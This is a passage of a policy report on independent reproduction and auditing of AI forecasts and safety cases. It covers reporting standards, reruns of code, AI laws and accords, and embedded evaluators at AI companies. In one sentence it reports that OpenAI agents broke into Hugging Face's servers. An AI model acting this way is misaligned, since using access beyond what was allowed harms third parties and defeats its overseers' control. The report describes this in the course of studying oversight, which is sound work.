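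The security nonprofit NTI (2026) has described a working group on biological tests that will define what a report must contain for others to reproduce or validate a result. That standard may become the closest thing to a checklist for reruns.

Reporting standards are less developed for arguments than for test results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a format that lists an audit's key claims beside their justifications, and IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers companies a common standard for reporting the risks of AI they use internally. Forecasters have no equivalent, but they could adapt STREAM's requirement to state in advance what result would change the conclusion.

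### Reasons to withhold, and what the remedies lose

A test of whether AI can help someone build a weapon may contain instructions for building one, but these can be redacted. The sample question in STREAM hides the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps while still showing what kind of task it is and that it is slightly harder than the median question. Readers can't check whether the answer key to a redacted question is right, though. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts information about biological tests into three levels: public, shared among trusted networks, and private. In March 2025 it put example tasks in the public level, but none of the three reports from that spring included one. Danger alone is therefore a poor explanation for why they left examples out.

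Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because companies may train later models on them, deliberately or not. The usual remedy is to keep some questions private. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) suggests withholding a large proportion, since developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones then suggests contamination.

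This control is imprecise. With 100 questions in each part and scores around 80%, a gap of up to 11 points could be chance. A larger gap can also have a cause other than contamination, as Barry suspected when Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell after METR's public tasks were excluded. Outsiders also can't check private questions for badly written ones. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, which began in July 2026, lets researchers submit models for testing on hidden data, initially in image analysis. The researchers get an uncontaminated score but still have to trust that the test is sound.

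A company with commercial secrets to protect can sometimes compromise by publishing growth rates instead of levels. If Anthropic said only that its training compute had grown fourfold in two years, forecasters could still work out the gain from algorithms, but they would have to guess the starting level. Publishing averages, as METR does for the time humans take on its tasks, loses information in a similar way.

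Reed and colleagues suggest that when a company can't safely summarise some details, such as its best prompting methods, it should give the full account to an independent party, who would publicly confirm that the testing was sound. This keeps the details secret, but readers can't check the independent party's opinion.

Authors have limited time, especially forecasters working in small groups. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Reuel and colleagues are more doubtful about forms, which developers have seldom adopted, and prefer software that collects the information automatically. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* argues that some tests are not worth their burden.

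Forecasters could save time by writing full entries only for inputs that move the date by more than, say, six months. They might then skip an input that matters only in combination with another, such as Cotra's cap. Missing documentation also takes up other people's time, as it did for Barrett and colleagues.

Finally, precise numbers can give readers false confidence. Crox's 2.5% for present automation is a judgement, but in a table of inputs it looks as solid as Epoch's measured growth rates. Labelling each input as a measurement or a judgement helps, and so does giving a range. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. But that interval accounts only for chance in which questions, out of many similar ones, were on the test. It would be just as narrow if the test measured the wrong skill, and NIST's *New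 Report* warns that common methods can misstate even the uncertainty they are meant to measure.

Scores for good reporting can mislead in the same way, because a developer could advertise a high STREAM score as if it were a safety rating. Reuel and colleagues avoid this by listing missing fields without giving grades, but developers may then feel less pressure to fill them in.

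## Who could make outside checking routine

Developers have seldom adopted reporting forms on their own, so someone has to require the inputs and someone has to check the work. Leading economics journals do both, because they publish a paper only after their own staff have rerun its code. Nobody has that power over AI forecasts and safety cases, which authors mostly publish themselves. By December 2026, new laws and voluntary agreements provided some access to the inputs for safety cases, but mostly to regulators or to auditors the companies choose.

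### Journals that rerun the code first

In 2019, the American Economic Association (AEA) began rerunning the code behind all conditionally accepted papers at its journals. Authors send in a package with their data, code and a README file of instructions. The data editor's staff, many of them trained undergraduates, run the code and compare the output with the paper. If something fails, the authors get a report and try again. The AEA Data Editor counts 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 each, and most papers need no more than two rounds. Authors cooperate because their papers aren't published until the package works.

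The system also works with confidential data. Under the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, authors who can't release their data must still publish the code, document the data's source, keep the files for at least five years and help people who want to repeat the work. Someone with access to the confidential files can also do the rerun. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* instructs that person to rely only on the README, take no code or instructions directly from the author and report any contact with the author.

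When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it did the opposite and asked Anthropic many questions. Some of the answers that settled its doubts never appeared in the public text. Asking is probably the faster way to learn confidential details, and it uncovered the error about training pressure in the 2025 pilot. But the AEA's rule requires the author to put missing details in the document, where the next reviewer will find them. A developer could get both benefits by letting reviewers ask anything and then adding each answer to at least the internal version of the report.

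Rules like these seem to work. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, researchers used an AI-assisted workflow to rerun 384 studies from the three top political science journals. They fully reproduced 29.6% of the studies published before the journals adopted rules on data access, and 79.8% of those published after. They reproduced 237 of the 251 studies with an accessible package. The other 133 studies had no accessible package, so about nine in ten failures came from missing material. Old code can stop working as software changes, which may make the earlier papers look worse than they were, but this could explain at most 14 of the failures.

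A working package can still produce an unsound result. In a check of 110 recent papers in economics and political science, researchers reproduced more than 85% of the claims, but when they varied the analysis, only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

### The Covid model that a stranger reran

Journals can take months, but governments sometimes act on a forecast within days. In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published Report 9, which used a simulation to predict deaths and demand for intensive care in the UK. The report helped shape government policy, but the team did not release the simulation's code immediately, and critics in the media attacked the model.

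Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then reran it for CODECHECK, a project he runs with Daniel Nüst. Someone independent runs the code and data that a researcher submits, and CODECHECK publishes a certificate of the results. Eglen confirmed Report 9's key finding about how far measures such as social distancing would reduce deaths and demand on hospitals. The University of Cambridge notes that he did not review the epidemiology. He also used CovidSim, a reimplementation of the model, so the certificate is weaker evidence about the code as it stood in March.

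A second group went further in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*. They first recovered the March predictions from the March inputs, then found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well if it had started with a higher R0, the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Reproducing the predictions therefore cleared the program that the newspapers had attacked, and updating the inputs showed that the original R0 was too low.

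Reruns of this kind take little work when authors prepare for them. Eglen (2020) reports in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* that rerunning another Imperial paper on Covid was straightforward and took several hours of computing. The authors had supplied all the code and a file that rebuilds the software it needs. Rerunning Report 9 required a computing cluster at Cambridge's applied mathematics department and help from a colleague. Mozilla helped fund the project, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen’s Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months because the reviewers had to judge an argument.

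### Paying for reruns of AI forecasts

Funders come closest to having a journal's power over forecasters. A foundation could hold back the last part of a grant until someone outside the project has reproduced the forecast's headline date from the public files. Open Philanthropy has already asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report, so this would be a small step for a funder like it. The condition wouldn't apply to a company that funds the safety case for its own model.

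Offering a bounty takes no special authority. The $500 payments for errors in the *AI 2027* model went to critics whose findings had moved its forecast date by more than two years. But a bounty pays only for mistakes. Someone with a one-in-five chance of finding a $500 error can expect to earn $100 on average, which buys an hour or two of a programmer's time. If nobody claims the money, readers can't tell whether careful people found nothing or nobody looked. A flat fee for a written rerun, with a bonus for each error, would also pay for reruns that confirm the results.

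Paying for every rerun would be expensive, but a funder could pay for a random sample. If a group publishes four updates a year and each has a one-in-four chance of being rerun, the group has a 68% chance of facing at least one rerun. Since any of the four could be picked, the group would have to keep its files in order for all of them.

Someone also has to repeat the work as the inputs change. The AI Futures Project revises its own forecasts every few months, but Davidson's 2023 model was updated with 2025 growth rates only when an outsider, Crox, did it. Rerunning on a fixed schedule works for inputs that change slowly, such as chip prices. But at the pace METR measured in late 2026, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a safety case that argues a model is incapable of something needs to be rerun with every major release.

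### AI agents as checkers

With AI agents, the simplest reruns could cost almost nothing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks, using the original data and code from 54 papers. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better than Codex. The researchers removed identifying details from the files so that the agents couldn't recall the answers. They also concentrated on results that reproduce with the available materials, so the agents would probably do worse on the incomplete packages found in practice.

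Agents find it much harder to write the code themselves. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a little over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors produced by the strongest models matched the papers' exactly after rounding. The models did better on descriptive statistics, such as averages, than on the papers' main results. All the agents struggled to get whole tables and papers right, partly because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each number right 95% of the time, independently, will complete a table of 20 numbers without a mistake only 36% of the time. The best combination of model and supporting software almost perfectly reproduced twice as many tables as the worst.

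When an agent's number doesn't match the published one, the agent may have made a mistake or the paper may have left out a step. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasts contain a real error, and an agent flags nine of them along with 14 of the 90 sound ones. Only 39% of its flags point to real errors, so a person has to check all 23 flagged forecasts, which is still much less work than checking all 100.

Both studies came out in the first half of 2026, and models have improved a lot since, so agents can probably do more now than these results show. But an agent that only reran the April 2025 *AI 2027* code would have missed its bug. A funder could ask agents to run the model backwards and compare the write-up with the code for every new version of a forecast, as titotal did for *AI 2027*.

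AI agents are less suitable for judging safety cases, because the agent might have been built by the company under review or share the fault it is looking for. Using another developer's model solves the first problem, but that model might still share the fault, since companies train their models in similar ways.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

None of the main rules in force or agreed by December 2026 requires a developer to publish enough for an outsider to rerun its safety case.

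| Rule | Public | Outside auditor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | No required access | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | No required access | Incident reports, to a shorter deadline |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary to sign | Summaries, where they help with the risk | Access to the model, with exceptions | Full report, with samples from the tests |
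| White House accord, voluntary | A roadmap for safety controls | Access not specified in the dated commitments | Not specified in the dated commitments |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outsiders can dispute a summary, but they can't reproduce a result from it. The compute threshold may also leave gaps. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year fell below it.

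New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Neither state requires an independent audit.

The EU's code gives a regulator far more. Companies can sign it as one way to meet their duties under the AI Act, which bind them whether or not they sign. For each of their riskiest models, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a full report that includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use these to check whether the developer scored the answers sensibly, which readers of the public summary can't do. Signatories also have to let independent evaluators test the model, unless it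 resembles one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its deadlines were announced in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments calls for publishing their findings.

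Auditors have complained that the accord sets no rules for their profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. A commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors work for companies that sell such audits and could gain from rules that shut out newcomers. Their complaint is still reasonable, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a lenient auditor.

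Separately, Newsday (2026) reports that a June executive order lets the US government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Outsiders could not see the results of these reviews or the framework for them, which was confidential. In September, policy groups asked the president to publish the framework and urged a transparent process (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

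### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In economics, the association pays the data editor, and authors don't pick who checks their paper. AI companies could copy this by each paying a fixed share into a fund and letting a separate body assign the reviewers.

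At present each AI company chooses its own outside checkers. Anthropic has given six people from METR employee-like access, with company laptops and desks, and compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. The comparison overstates their independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI picked Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot it announced in November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes each one's work). Transluce has six weeks on site and Apollo has four months. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

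The rules on publication differ in ways that matter to readers:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect the conclusions |
| What employees say | Staff encouraged to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

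Anthropic's terms give the company no veto, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a weak argument.

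Even a small redaction can remove something an outsider needs. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the risk from gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation. OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the comparison. METR's conclusions did not change, but readers lost part of the record of what the review had achieved. By contrast, after its later reviews of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, METR could list the issues that Anthropic had resolved.

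### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer inside a company also depends on what the company's employees feel free to say. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

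OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons or link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

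The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had this access for recruiting, asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

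Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the findings of OpenAI's investigation. The accounts also address slightly different questions, since someone can share information in good faith and still break a policy. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, which would make an honest misunderstanding more likely. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is right.

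The law offers little protection to employees who take their concerns to an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects certain staff only when they report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which is one of the four assessors in the November pilot. Whether it has narrowed what auditors can see is harder to judge. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees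 and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An approved list at least tells employees what they may do. But a worried employee is unlikely to approach a reviewer who must first tell the employer, and Von Arx thinks reviewers learn what they have missed by talking to staff. METR now works inside both companies, so its reports may eventually show how much the difference in access matters.
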